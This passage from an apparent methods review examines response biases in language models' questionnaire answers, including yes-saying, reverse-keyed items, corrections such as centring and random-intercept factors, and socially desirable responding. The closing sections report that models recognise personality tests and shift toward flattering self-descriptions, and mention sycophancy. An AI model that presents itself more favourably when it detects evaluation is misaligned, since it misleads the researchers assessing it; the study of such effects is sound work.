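People who agree that they worry tend to disagree that they keep their cool, whereas models that agree with one statement tend to agree with the other. For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90% in models and from 9 to 16% in people.

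Five of the models gave the same number to all 300 items, which is pure directional bias. The result holds without them: every correlation is still clearly positive (the middle row), and the bias share stays above three quarters for every trait.

A share this high can come from a large bias or from small differences in the trait, and both seem to contribute. The models' estimated traits cluster near the midpoint of the scale, whichever trait is measured, while their biases vary widely. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, also found weak differences in trait scores when they gave a Big Five inventory to a larger panel of 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. The 81 to 90% has a different denominator, because it is a share of only the systematic differences between models.

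### Consistent answers that depend on the keying

The same inventory can appear reliable or unreliable depending on which items it includes. Meyer and colleagues showed this by adding 24 risk-taking scales and tasks, which 1,507 people had completed in a laboratory for an earlier study, to the five Big Five scales. The share of reverse-keyed items in these 29 instruments ranged from none to half.

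If directional bias were the only thing that models differed in, all raw answers would correlate at some positive value $r$. Reverse-scoring would flip the sign for every pair of items with opposite keying. In a long scale with a share $p$ of reverse-keyed items, the average correlation would then be about

$$\bar r \approx r\,(1 - 2p)^2$$

The average correlation is $r$ when no item is reverse-keyed, a quarter of $r$ when a quarter of the items are, and about zero in a balanced scale. If the items measured a real trait, it would not change with the share of reverse-keyed items.

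The models' answers came close to the pattern that bias alone would produce. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the average correlation between items was 0.61 and Cronbach's alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was near zero. The decline was almost linear across all 29 instruments (r = −.95, 95% CI −.98 to −.90).

For people, the correlation between the share of reverse-keyed items and consistency was only −.41. Their answers were less consistent than the models' on forward-keyed instruments and much more consistent on balanced ones. People and models answered the same instruments, so any other differences between instruments with many reverse-keyed items and the rest, such as age or subject, can't account for most of the gap. Meyer and colleagues attribute the milder human decline to a known effect of reverse wording, which seems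 to make items slightly worse measures of the trait.

On some balanced instruments the models' alpha was negative, down to −0.52. Bias alone would make alpha negative on a balanced scale, so these values need not be errors. For example, if the raw answers to ten items correlate at 0.3 only because of bias, reverse-scoring makes the correlation negative for the 25 pairs with opposite keying and leaves it positive for the 20 pairs with the same keying. The average correlation is then −0.03, and alpha is −0.48.

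The lowest value came from a behavioural task. The models' choices between lotteries were no more consistent than their ratings when the risky option changed position, although researchers sometimes use such tasks because choices seem harder to distort than self-descriptions. One task, Decisions from Description, deserves some caution because the position of the risky option coincides with whether the lotteries involve gains or losses. A model that avoids risk with gains and seeks it with losses, as many people do, would therefore appear to favour one answer letter.

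### Prompts, negation and model size

A result like this could be an accident of one prompt. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison of instruments under ten prompting conditions. The conditions varied three things:

- whether the model saw the preceding items or met each one in a fresh conversation;
- whether it generated an answer or the researchers read off the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers;
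- whether the response options appeared in the usual order or reversed.

In some conditions, the model continued from a real person's recorded answers to give it a realistic history. The correlation with the share of reverse-keyed items stayed between −.83 and −.95 across all ten conditions. However, the researchers ran only the open models in all ten and tested the proprietary models only in the standard condition.

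Overlooked negations don't seem to explain the pattern. Reverse-keyed items often contain "not" or "never", and language models handle negation unreliably, so a model that missed these words would seem to agree with both halves of a scale. But a 30-item impulsiveness questionnaire in the battery has only one explicitly negated item and still fits the pattern. When Meyer and colleagues dropped every negated reverse-keyed item from the Big Five inventory, the forward–reverse correlations changed by between −.03 and +.08. Models could still miss reversals that don't use a negation, such as "I keep my cool" as the opposite of worrying. The bias would then partly reflect shallow reading, which is compatible with the definition of a response style.

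Among the 46 open models, larger ones tended to have a smaller bias, but the correlations between bias and number of parameters were only −.14 to −.25 depending on the trait, and none was statistically significant. With 46 models, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be significant, so a modest benefit of size could easily have gone undetected. The relationship between keying and consistency was nearly the same in models above and below the median size of 7.5 billion parameters.

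Across all the instruments, the ten proprietary models averaged 0.23 on a summary measure of absolute bias, compared with 0.48 for the open models. Within the Big Five inventory, the difference was significant for agreeableness and neuroticism. The proprietary models' typical bias equalled that of the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare the models with the average of all human respondents, a stricter test by which every group of models looks biased. They prefer this test because averaging removes noise from the human answers. But averaging also cancels out the biases of real yes-sayers and no-sayers, so the comparison with individual people seems fairer.

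The make-up of the panel limits how far the bias share of 81 to 90% generalizes. Forty-six of the 56 models are open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, half of those have at most 7.5 billion, and several sizes from the same family count as separate respondents. The ten proprietary models (three from Anthropic, three from OpenAI, two from Alibaba and one each from Google and xAI) also showed positive forward–reverse correlations, but weaker ones. Ten models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A correlation of +.3, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval from about −.4 to +.8. A panel of leading models would probably have a lower bias share, but these data are not enough to estimate how much lower.

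### Why plain yes-saying doesn't fit

Some models in this panel are yes-sayers and others are no-sayers, so their biases lie on both sides of zero. If training had made all models agreeable, the biases would all lie on one side. Meyer and colleagues therefore reject both yes-saying and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the explanation, and they leave the cause open.

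Their argument rules out a common push towards agreement, but individual models could still be yes-sayers in the ordinary sense, for reasons that differ from model to model. Only differences between models can produce a general factor, so the split between yes-saying and no-saying models could create a spurious one.

How general that factor would be depends on whether a model that says yes on one questionnaire also says yes on others. Meyer and colleagues report that a model's bias is most consistent in direction and size within one inventory, fairly consistent within one type of instrument, and less consistent between self-reports and tasks. The bias was also larger on risk instruments (0.51 on average) than on personality scales (0.30). It therefore seems to depend partly on the inventory and not only on the model. That would produce a weaker general factor plus a smaller factor for each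 inventory, instead of one factor running through every questionnaire.

Unlike yes-saying, desirable responding reverses with the keying, just as the trait does, so the $\sigma_t^2$ in the formulas is the variance of the two together. The 10 to 19% left for the "trait" in models is therefore an upper limit on what the trait itself contributes, and it could contain a general factor of its own.

Zierahn and colleagues may have found such a factor. Four of the five traits in their data merged into one, with correlations of at least .92. A comparison of base models with their instruction-tuned versions also showed that alignment training moved scores towards approved traits. This shift makes desirable responding a more likely explanation than yes-saying, though yes-saying could also contribute if the scales are unbalanced.

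### "No" to every question?

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports a seemingly opposite result, that models lean towards "no" in English whether "no" signals agreement or disagreement. Braun tested five models on nine legal-text classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish. A neutral version of a question offered two options, such as classifying a sentence as "Definition" or "Other". Other versions asked whether the sentence defines a term, whether the model agrees that it does, and whether the model disagrees.

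Rephrasing the neutral question as a yes/no question increased answers equivalent to the second option ("Other") by 31 to 203%, and asking for agreement increased them by 29 to 187%. With "Do you disagree?", "no" stands for the first option instead. Braun reports that "no" still became more frequent in four of the five models, and concludes that they are biased towards the word itself rather than any meaning.

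That conclusion depends on an odd baseline. Braun compares the number of "no" answers to the disagreement question with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. But a consistent model would answer "no" when it had chosen the first option, and "no" answers were less frequent than first-option choices in all five models. The forward–reverse logic gives a cleaner check, because a model that treats agreeing and disagreeing as opposites answers "yes" to one of the two questions and "no" to the other, so its "yes" rates should average 50%. The rates below are calculated from Braun's counts for about 3,400 English questions.

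| Model | Yes to "Do you agree?" | Yes to "Do you disagree?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the models lean towards "yes" on this measure, and GPT-4o leans neither way. All five choose the first option less often whenever the question changes from the neutral form, whichever word expresses that option. Part of this drop could come from the neutral version, which listed that option first and may have attracted extra answers to it.

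The data aren't good evidence for yes-saying either. Braun tried only one wording per condition, and "Do you disagree that the sentence is defining a term?" is confusing enough that a model might answer "no" to mean that the sentence isn't a definition. All the texts are legal, and the German and Polish results show no consistent direction. In Polish, for instance, the yes/no version cut the smallest Llama model's "no" answers by 29% but multiplied Gemma's by more than six. The data do show that wording alone can change a large share of a model's answers.

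Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, objects that Braun's design runs in only one direction, so it cannot distinguish a preference for a word from a tendency to agree. Parikh asks about twenty everyday decisions, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow, with a separate question for each option. A model that simply picks one option will say yes to half of the questions.

When asked "Is Luna the better choice?", 106 models said yes 48% of the time on average, which looks like no bias. The rate fell to 31% when the question named both options first, and rose to 71% when the question was "Should I go with Luna?" Some of this variation is reasonable, because both names can be good enough and a model may decline to rank two matters of taste. But the same models can look like no-sayers or yes-sayers depending on the wording.

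Models also differed widely around the 48% average. Claude Haiku 4.5 said yes 24% of the time and GPT-3.5-Turbo 91%, even though two names can't each be better than the other. Older models tended to agree more when the user added "right?" to the statement. When Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters, much of that extra agreement disappeared, so part of it had been a habit of answering "yes".

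### A word, a place on the page or a verdict

A lean towards "no" in an ordinary yes/no question can come from the word itself, from its position in the list of options, or from a tendency to reject what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tried to separate these sources using twenty moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials.

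The design crosses three variations: the question asks whether the model approves of a course of action or opposes it, the answers appear in either order, and the labels are either "yes" and "no" or neutral ones such as A and B. Each bias is measured on a scale from −1 to +1. Comparing the two answer orders splits the overall yes/no bias exactly into a preference for a position and a preference for a word. The versions with neutral labels show what Huang calls verdict attachment, a preference for the affirmative answer whether the question is about approving or opposing.

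Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall bias, −0.91, with −0.70 from a pull towards the word "no" and −0.21 from a pull towards the option printed last. Its verdict attachment was close to zero. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had an overall bias of only −0.08 and would have passed an ordinary check with reversed questions. But with neutral labels, its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest of all. The words "yes" and "no" must have hidden this attachment, presumably because a pull away from "yes" offset the pull towards the affirmative verdict.

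Luna's preference comes closest to yes-saying as psychologists define it, while Sonnet 4.5's is closer to a preference for certain labels and positions. The directional bias $b_i$ that Meyer and colleagues estimate combines all such preferences. This estimate is enough to show that questionnaire scores differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, but the search for a single cause looks unpromising because two models may have the same $b_i$ for different reasons. All 23 configurations in Huang's study had at least one preference statistically distinguishable from zero, so the problem persists in newer and stronger models.

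Longer reasoning reduced some pulls but not others. It brought Sonnet 4.5's overall bias 0.70 closer to zero, and Claude Opus 5's 0.28 closer. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most extensive reasoning nearly removed the pull towards a position but left the pull towards a word in place. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22, while its overall bias did not change. A simple reversed question would not have shown this improvement.

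Huang's other result bears more directly on questionnaires. The pull depends on how decided the model is. To measure this, Huang also had models rate each course of action on graded scales, which gives a stance $\theta$ from −1 to +1, and fitted the probability of choosing a given course as

$$p_\pm = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta \pm m)/s}}$$

The sign depends on whether the wording favours that course or works against it, $m$ is the strength of the pull, and $s$ sets how gradually choices follow the stance. (This $m$ is not the midpoint in the response equation.) With a pull of 0.3 and an $s$ of 0.2, a model with no stance chooses the course 82% of the time under one wording and 18% under the other. A model with a stance of 0.9 chooses it more than 99% of the time under one and 95% under the other. The same pull therefore barely affects answers when the model has a firm view.

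The response equation adds the same bias to every answer, so it misses bias that varies between items. If personality items work like the dilemmas, directional bias should be strongest where a model has little to report, as with an item such as "I like to go to parties." Models cluster near the midpoint of every trait, which fits this reading. The larger bias on risk instruments may fit it too. Meyer and colleagues attribute that difference to training data that contain less about these instruments than about personality tests.

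Models do show stable differences when the material gives them more to judge. Kriegmair and Wulff found that a model's departures from the consensus ratings of individual words on one property could be predicted from its departures on the other thirteen. For each model, this worked on average 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as prediction from other models' departures. These departures exclude each model's constant offset. All ten of their models were larger than the median open model in the questionnaire panel, so size as well as the task may partly explain the contrast with the questionnaire results. The offsets were still substantial for ratings of how moral a word is, which is among the properties closest to the subject of value questionnaires.

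## Reverse-keyed items, balanced scales and statistical corrections

Suppose a model's raw answers to an extraversion scale average 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.6 on the reverse-keyed ones, where 5 means strong agreement. The model agrees that it is outgoing and also, a little less firmly, that it is withdrawn. Four common methods, all of which need reverse-keyed items, can be used to get an extraversion score from such answers: averaging after reverse-scoring, estimating the bias toward agreement directly, centring the answers, and fitting a statistical factor for the bias.

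### Averages and estimators

Reverse-scoring turns the 3.6 into 2.4. On a balanced scale, the average of 4.2 and 2.4 is 3.3, just above the midpoint. The score would be 4.2 with only forward-keyed items, 3.84 with 20% reverse-keyed items, and 2.4 with only reverse-keyed items, so the choice of items can make this model look like an extravert or an introvert.

Meyer and colleagues showed the same thing with real answers. For each of their 56 models, they built one profile from forward-keyed items and another from reverse-keyed items, across 14 scales and tasks. The average person's two profiles nearly coincided, with a mean absolute bias of 0.09. The models' biases ranged from 0.15 to 0.99, and even Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 had clearly different profiles on the two sets of items.

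A more direct correction solves the response equation for the trait and the bias. Using raw averages and leaving out noise, the estimators are

$$m + \hat t_i = m + \frac{\bar x_{i,\text{forward}} - \bar x_{i,\text{reverse}}}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat b_i = \frac{\bar x_{i,\text{forward}} + \bar x_{i,\text{reverse}}}{2} - m$$

For the example, the trait score is 3 + 0.6/2 = 3.3 and the bias is 7.8/2 − 3 = 0.9.

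On a balanced scale, this trait score equals the ordinary reverse-scored average. On a partly balanced scale, it is better because it weights the two kinds of items equally, however many there are of each. With eight forward-keyed and two reverse-keyed items, it still gives 3.3, while the ordinary average gives 3.84. However, the trait score is less precise with this split because an average of two items is noisy. Its error variance is 56% higher than with five items of each kind.

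*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) applied the same half-sum to 37 models. Each model answered Lithuanian workplace questionnaires in the role of 100 real employees and was compared with the full sample of 263. Twenty-nine models leaned further towards agreement than the employees, with Nova 2 Lite the furthest at 1.26 human standard deviations. All six Claude models leaned less towards agreement than the employees, with Claude Sonnet 5 the lowest at −0.54. Most of the 37 were within half a standard deviation of the human average, which is a fairly small bias. But the models had personas to draw on, and their answers without one could be more biased.

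### Three explanations for the same two averages

The estimators' accuracy depends on the response equation, which adds the same bias to every item and assumes that the model understood them all. Other assumptions can produce the same averages of 4.2 and 3.6.

| What the model does | True trait score | Estimated trait score | Estimated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.9 to every answer | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
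| Has no bias, but reads three quarters of the reverse-keyed items as if they were forward-keyed | 4.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Adds 1.2 to forward-keyed and 0.6 to reverse-keyed items | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.9 |

In the second row, the model really is outgoing. It should answer 1.8 to the reverse-keyed items, but it misses words like "not" and "rarely" in three quarters of them and answers 4.2 to those. The analyst mistakes this for yes-saying and lowers the model's extraversion score.

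Misreading can be distinguished from yes-saying when a questionnaire covers several traits. If a model misses a share $q$ of the reversals, its estimated bias is $q\,t_i$, which has the same sign as its trait. A misreader that is high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism would therefore look like a yes-sayer on the agreeableness scale and a no-sayer on the neuroticism scale, while a real yes-sayer would look like one on both. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias is fairly stable in direction within an inventory, which is hard to explain by misreading.

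If misreading were the only problem, the forward and reverse averages would correlate positively across models only if the models missed more than half of the reversals, which is worse than guessing each item's direction at random. Dropping negated items also hardly changed the correlations, so misreading is unlikely to be the main cause of the bias in that panel. It could still matter for individual small models.

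Work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent the meaning of a text, suggests the same conclusion. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, embedded 50 Big Five items and found that opposites from the same trait were about as similar (.58) as items from different traits (.57). The embeddings therefore represented opposites much like unrelated statements. A model that based its answers on such embeddings would have a forward–reverse correlation near zero, far below the +.61 to +.81 that Meyer and colleagues observed. This evidence is only suggestive, since a chat model does much more with an item than embed it.

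In the table's third row, the items differ in how strongly the bias affects them. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls it improbable that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items would elicit equal amounts of yes-saying, especially since reverse-keyed items often contain negations. The limits of the scale should also cause differences, because an answer already close to 5 can rise only slightly.

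Unequal sensitivity matters for general factors because the leftover bias has the same sign on every scale. In the fifty-item example with five unrelated traits, the balanced scales didn't correlate. If yes-saying affected the forward-keyed items twice as strongly as the reverse-keyed ones, with the same average strength as before, the scales would correlate at .23 and one component would account for 38% of their variance instead of 20%. Balanced keying would then have removed most, but not all, of the spurious factor.

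Finally, a bias estimated on one questionnaire may not apply to another. Researchers might estimate a model's bias on a balanced personality inventory and subtract it from the model's scores on a questionnaire that has no reverse-keyed items. If the model in the example had a bias of 1.5 on the second questionnaire, this correction would leave a bias of 0.6. If it had no bias there, the correction would introduce a bias of −0.9. Since a model's bias does vary between kinds of instrument, each questionnaire needs its own reverse-keyed items.

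### Centring each model's answers

Centring corrects individual answers instead of scale scores. The analyst computes a model's average raw answer over a balanced set of items. The trait cancels in this average, leaving only the midpoint plus the bias. In the example the average is 3.9, which is 0.9 above the midpoint, so the analyst subtracts 0.9 from every answer. The forward average becomes 3.3 and the reverse average becomes 2.7, which is also 3.3 after reverse-scoring. The two sets of items now agree, and the corrected answers can be used in a factor analysis of single items.

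If the set is unbalanced, the average contains some of the trait, and centring removes that too. With a share $p$ of reverse-keyed items, centring a scale on its own items leaves only

$$1 - (1 - 2p)^2$$

of the model's distance from the midpoint. With 20% reverse-keyed items the remainder is 64%, and the example model scores 3.19 instead of 3.3. With no reverse-keyed items nothing remains, and every model scores exactly 3.

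Centring answers across several scales that have only forward-keyed items forces every model's scale scores to add up to the same total, so a model that scores higher on one scale must score lower on another. Five such scales with equal variances would have an average correlation of −.25, whatever the models were like. Centring would remove a shared disposition to be organised, calm and kind along with the yes-saying, so finding no general factor afterwards would not be evidence that the models lacked one.

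This is a practical problem in research on values, where questionnaires usually ask how important each value is and have no items to reverse. Some researchers recommend centring value ratings anyway, to correct for differences in how people use the scale. *Well-being as a function of person-country fit in human values* gives several reasons not to. One is that Borg and Bardi found that people's average rating across all values correlates with their well-being, so the average seems to reflect something real. Another is that centring lowers internal consistency. This objection is weaker, because removing a bias that all the items share should lower their consistency.

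### A random-intercept factor

Factor analysis normally gives each item one intercept, the expected answer of an average respondent. In *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006), Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman let the intercept vary between respondents. Aichholzer combined this idea with exploratory factor analysis, in which the items are free to load on any of the content factors:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_j + \sum_f \lambda_{jf}\,\eta_{if} + \alpha_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

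Here $\tau_j$ is item $j$'s usual intercept, $\eta_{if}$ is respondent $i$'s position on content factor $f$, and $\lambda_{jf}$ is the item's loading on that factor. The new term $\alpha_i$ is the respondent's directional bias, which has a loading of 1 on every raw item. It is constrained to be uncorrelated with the content factors, and its variance is the only additional quantity to estimate.

In Aichholzer's data from German adults, including that extra quantity brought the observed loadings closer to the ideal pattern, in which each item loads only on its own trait. Similarity to that pattern rose from .73 to .90 on one Big Five questionnaire and from .78 to .84 on the other. Yes-saying explained little of the variance in these questionnaires, so even a small directional bias can blur the factors in an item-level analysis.

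A random intercept has some advantages over centring. The analyst can test whether the variance of the bias differs from zero and relate the bias to other variables, such as a model's size. It also works better for partly balanced questionnaires. Aichholzer suggests fixing the loadings at 1 for a balanced subset of items and estimating them freely for the rest, which would also allow for unequal sensitivity. *Factorial structure of Individual Work Performance Questionnaire (Version 1.0) revisited* reports that the random-intercept approach was more precise than an exploratory alternative, especially on poorly balanced scales.

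This correction still needs reverse-keyed items. *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* points out that the factor captures everything that affects all items uniformly. If all the items are forward-keyed, that includes any trait they share.

The small size of language model panels is a further problem. Aichholzer had 1,428 people for a 44-item questionnaire, while Meyer and colleagues had 56 models for 300 items. Standard maximum-likelihood factor analysis fails when a table has fewer rows (here, models) than columns (items). Averaging each trait's forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately before the analysis might avoid this, since it would leave ten columns.

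Nobody appears to have successfully fitted a random-intercept factor to language models' questionnaire answers. Sühr and colleagues came closest, but their BFI-2 model failed to converge. Their code let the yes-saying loadings differ from item to item, which is a lot to estimate from 100 personas. Fixing the loadings at 1 might have helped, but if the language model agreed equally under every persona, the factor would still have no variance. Plisiecki and colleagues did not include a separate factor for response style.

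Kriegmair and Wulff estimated one offset per model, but for ratings of words. Words can't be reverse-keyed, so the offset has the same weakness as a random intercept on an all-forward questionnaire. A model that attributes more moral significance to everything would get the same offset as one that tends to choose high numbers regardless of content.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a bifactor model, in which every item loads on one general factor and also on a narrower factor for its own subscale. They computed how much of the items' shared variance comes from the general factor. For a work-performance questionnaire, this was 45% in the employees and 58% on average in the 37 models. Across all four questionnaires, the models' figure was 8 to 12 percentage points higher than the employees'.

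This bifactor model has no term for yes-saying, so it measures a general factor without correcting it. Two of the four questionnaires have no reverse-keyed items, so yes-saying could have contributed to the increase there. It is a less likely cause on the other two, where yes-saying raises scores on ordinary items and lowers them on reverse-keyed ones. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė suspect that a model reduces a detailed persona to a single direction, such as "hardworking", and then answers every subscale accordingly. Each analysis compared personas played by one model, so the result is only weak evidence about differences between models.

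### The factor that remains among the items

Balanced keying removes yes-saying from the scale scores but not from the single answers, so it still appears in a factor analysis of items. It can usually be recognized by the signs of the loadings, since after reverse-scoring, positively and negatively keyed items load on the factor in opposite directions. *SENNA Inventory for the Assessment of Social and Emotional Skills* describes such a case among Brazilian students. Their average answer over balanced items was 2.95, almost exactly the midpoint, but it varied between students with a standard deviation of 0.37. Without a correction, one factor had positive loadings on negatively keyed scales and negative loadings on positively keyed ones, and the factor for amity, one of the skills the inventory is meant to measure, did not appear.

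Centring the answers on a balanced set gives a second test. If a large item-level factor then disappears, directional bias probably caused it. In the balanced fifty-item example with yes-saying, centring reduces the first component from 41% of the variance to about 5%, the same as with no response style. A factor that survives centring must come from something else, such as a real disposition or desirable responding.

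Forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items can split into separate factors for reasons other than yes-saying. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* reports an experiment in which people answered statements about whether one can change one's intelligence, or the same statements with the meaningless word "gavagai" in its place. The intelligence items formed a single factor, while the gavagai items formed two, one for statements that gavagai can change and one for statements that it can't. The two factors correlated at .59, so people answered fairly consistently even though the word has no meaning, and together the factors explained 83.3% of the variance that the items shared. A clear factor structure is therefore weak evidence that a questionnaire measures anything, in people or in models.

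Reverse wording can also create factors of its own. *Examining the Effect of Reverse Worded Items on the Factor Structure* compared versions of a questionnaire about enjoyment of thinking and found that a one-factor model fitted three alternative versions much better than the original. Researchers who overlook this may mistake a single trait for two.

Contreras wrote a new instrument for language models with about half of its 240 directly worded items reverse-keyed. Parallel analysis, which keeps factors larger than those in random data, kept 19 small factors that Contreras did not think were meaningful. Contreras attributed them to how the items were written or presented, and chose five factors based on fit, replication and interpretability. This was sensible, but it required judgement that a purely statistical rule would have avoided.

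### Screening for inconsistent answers

Researchers can discard a model's answers, instead of correcting them, if the answers contradict each other too often. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a clinical questionnaire with 567 true-or-false statements, has two scales for this purpose. True Response Inconsistency (TRIN) uses pairs of opposite statements and detects respondents who answer "true" to both or "false" to both. Variable Response Inconsistency (VRIN) detects contradictions in either direction, which are typical of careless or random answering.

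In *MindShift*, Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025) applied both scales to language models playing personas. They excluded Falcon-7B Instruct, which answered "true" to 96% of the statements, because of its TRIN score. They also judged results untrustworthy for models with a VRIN score above 80, the usual cutoff for people. Cronbach's alpha was mostly around 0.8 for models below that cutoff, but it began to fall at VRIN scores above 60.

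Vasiliuk and colleagues took these results as confirmation that the MMPI is valid for language models. The screening seems useful for finding models that answer too randomly to assess, but the conclusion goes too far. Random answering lowers alpha almost by definition, so the link between VRIN and alpha is expected, and a high alpha among the remaining models doesn't rule out yes-saying.

The cutoff may also be too lenient. MMPI scores are standardised to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and Vasiliuk and colleagues used the averages of language models to do this. If they did the same for VRIN, a score of 80 is three standard deviations above the average model, so an inconsistent model would pass in a panel where most models contradict themselves.

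Screening out the most biased models can't replace a correction, because moderately biased models remain. Bias still dominated Meyer and colleagues' panel without its five most extreme models.

### Changing the response format

Writing good reverse-keyed items takes a lot of work, so Meyer and colleagues propose a shortcut, which they describe as untested. They would reverse the response scale on half of the items, so that 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. Their own experiments showed that reversing the scale on every item doesn't help, because the answers to all the items still shift in the same direction.

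Whether reversing the response scale on half of the items would work depends on the kind of bias. A preference for high numbers or the last option raises agreement on one half of the items and lowers it on the other, so it cancels from the scale score. But a model that prefers the word "agree" will choose it wherever it appears, so that bias remains. Since Huang found preferences for both words and positions in current models, reversing the scale would probably remove only part of the bias.

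Combining both kinds of reversal would separate the parts. Let $a$ be the pull towards agreement and $p$ the pull towards high numbers. After recoding so that 5 always means strong agreement, the average distances from the midpoint are

| | Normal response scale | Reversed response scale |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-keyed items | $t + a + p$ | $t + a - p$ |
| Reverse-keyed items | $-t + a + p$ | $-t + a - p$ |

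The difference between the rows measures the trait, the difference between the columns measures the tendency to choose high numbers, and the overall average measures the tendency to agree. This requires four groups of items with similar content, or the same items asked twice.

Another option is to replace agreement ratings with the Expanded format, in which each answer is a full sentence, such as "I usually keep my cool" or "I rarely keep my cool". The study of reverse-worded items recommends this format because it controls yes-saying much better in people and makes the direction of the wording matter less. A language model could still favour the last sentence, so the order would have to vary. It could also still pick the most flattering sentence.

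## Socially approved answers

Language models describe themselves more favourably when they see more of a personality questionnaire at once. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) showed this by giving models 100 Big Five items in batches of different sizes. Each batch went into a fresh session, so a model saw only the items in that batch. The table shows GPT-4's average scores on a 1 to 5 scale.

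| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved towards the socially approved end, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. A shift of that size would move an average person past about 88% of other people.

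Salecha and colleagues also compared eight models on batches of one and ten items. All eight shifted in the approved direction, by 1.06 human standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3 and as little as 0.18 for Llama 2. These models are now several generations old, so the exact shifts are mainly of historical interest.

The proposed explanation is that models recognise a personality test and answer accordingly. After seeing five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five survey also shifted its answers to single items about as much as showing it five items at once did. Recognition is a plausible cause, but it can't explain why the shift differs so much between models that recognise the test about equally well. The two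 Claude 3 models shifted by only 0.29 and 0.62.

Yes-saying is a poor explanation for GPT-4's shift toward socially desirable answers. The shift was 1.22 on the standard questionnaire, which mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, 1.15 with only forward-keyed items, and still 0.54 with only reverse-keyed items. If larger batches had simply added yes-saying to a smaller desirable shift, the standard questionnaire's shift would have fallen between the other two, but it was the largest. The wording of the reversed items more likely explains their smaller shift, since they contained negations that may have made them harder to read or less obviously good or bad.

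### From a shift to a factor

These experiments compare each model with itself, but a general factor depends on differences between models. A larger batch increases a model's tendency to give approved answers ($s_i$ in the response equation), but this changes the correlations between scales only if $s_i$ increases more for some models than for others.

The eight models shifted by different amounts, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 human standard deviations. That spread could enlarge a general factor, but it could also shrink one if the models that shifted most had started with the least flattering scores. Eight models are too few to estimate a factor.

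The batch effect matters when comparing studies. With one item per prompt, GPT-4's scores all stayed within 0.64 points of the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues' standard condition also put each item in a fresh conversation, and their models clustered near the midpoint too. Those models may therefore have shown less social desirability bias than they would on a full questionnaire. The keying effect they found also appeared when models saw the preceding items, so it doesn't depend on this choice.

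Four traits nearly merged across Zierahn and colleagues' models, which is more direct evidence of a factor between models. If alignment training moved some models further towards approved answers than others, it would produce the variance in $s_i$ that a general factor requires.

Newer models can clearly give the answers people approve of when asked to. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 60 statements. Each model answered as 50 invented people, once as honestly as possible and once to make the best possible impression. On rating scales, answers shifted significantly towards the approved end for every model and trait, a total of 45 shifts. With paired statements of equal desirability, only 4 of the 45 remained significant. Because the models were instructed to make a good impression, the result shows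 that they can flatter a persona, but not how much they do so without being asked.

### Hiding the purpose of the question

Social scientists often reduce socially desirable answers by asking indirectly. In a factorial survey, people rate invented cases, called vignettes, in which several attributes vary at random. A landlord might read about an applicant's job, hobby, gender and sexual orientation, then rate how likely they would be to invite the applicant to view the flat. Researchers then use regression to estimate how much each attribute changed the rating, so no one has to state an opinion about a group.

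Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, compared people with eleven open-weight models on four such surveys. About 500 people took part in each survey, and most rated eight vignettes. In the landlord survey, people rated trans women 0.21 points lower than men who were not trans, on a five-point scale, and trans men 0.20 points lower. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B rated both groups 0.05 points higher. In the other surveys, many models also favoured groups that people had rated lower.

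This could mean that the models really favour these groups, so Weeber and colleagues gave them two other tests. On multiple-choice questions that often lacked the information needed to answer them, the models still tended to choose the stereotyped answer. When continuing the openings of Wikipedia articles, the models wrote more toxic text about African Americans than about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues concluded that vignettes, which reduce socially desirable answers in people, do not do so in models. They suspect that explicit words such as "trans" trigger approved behaviour learned in post-training.

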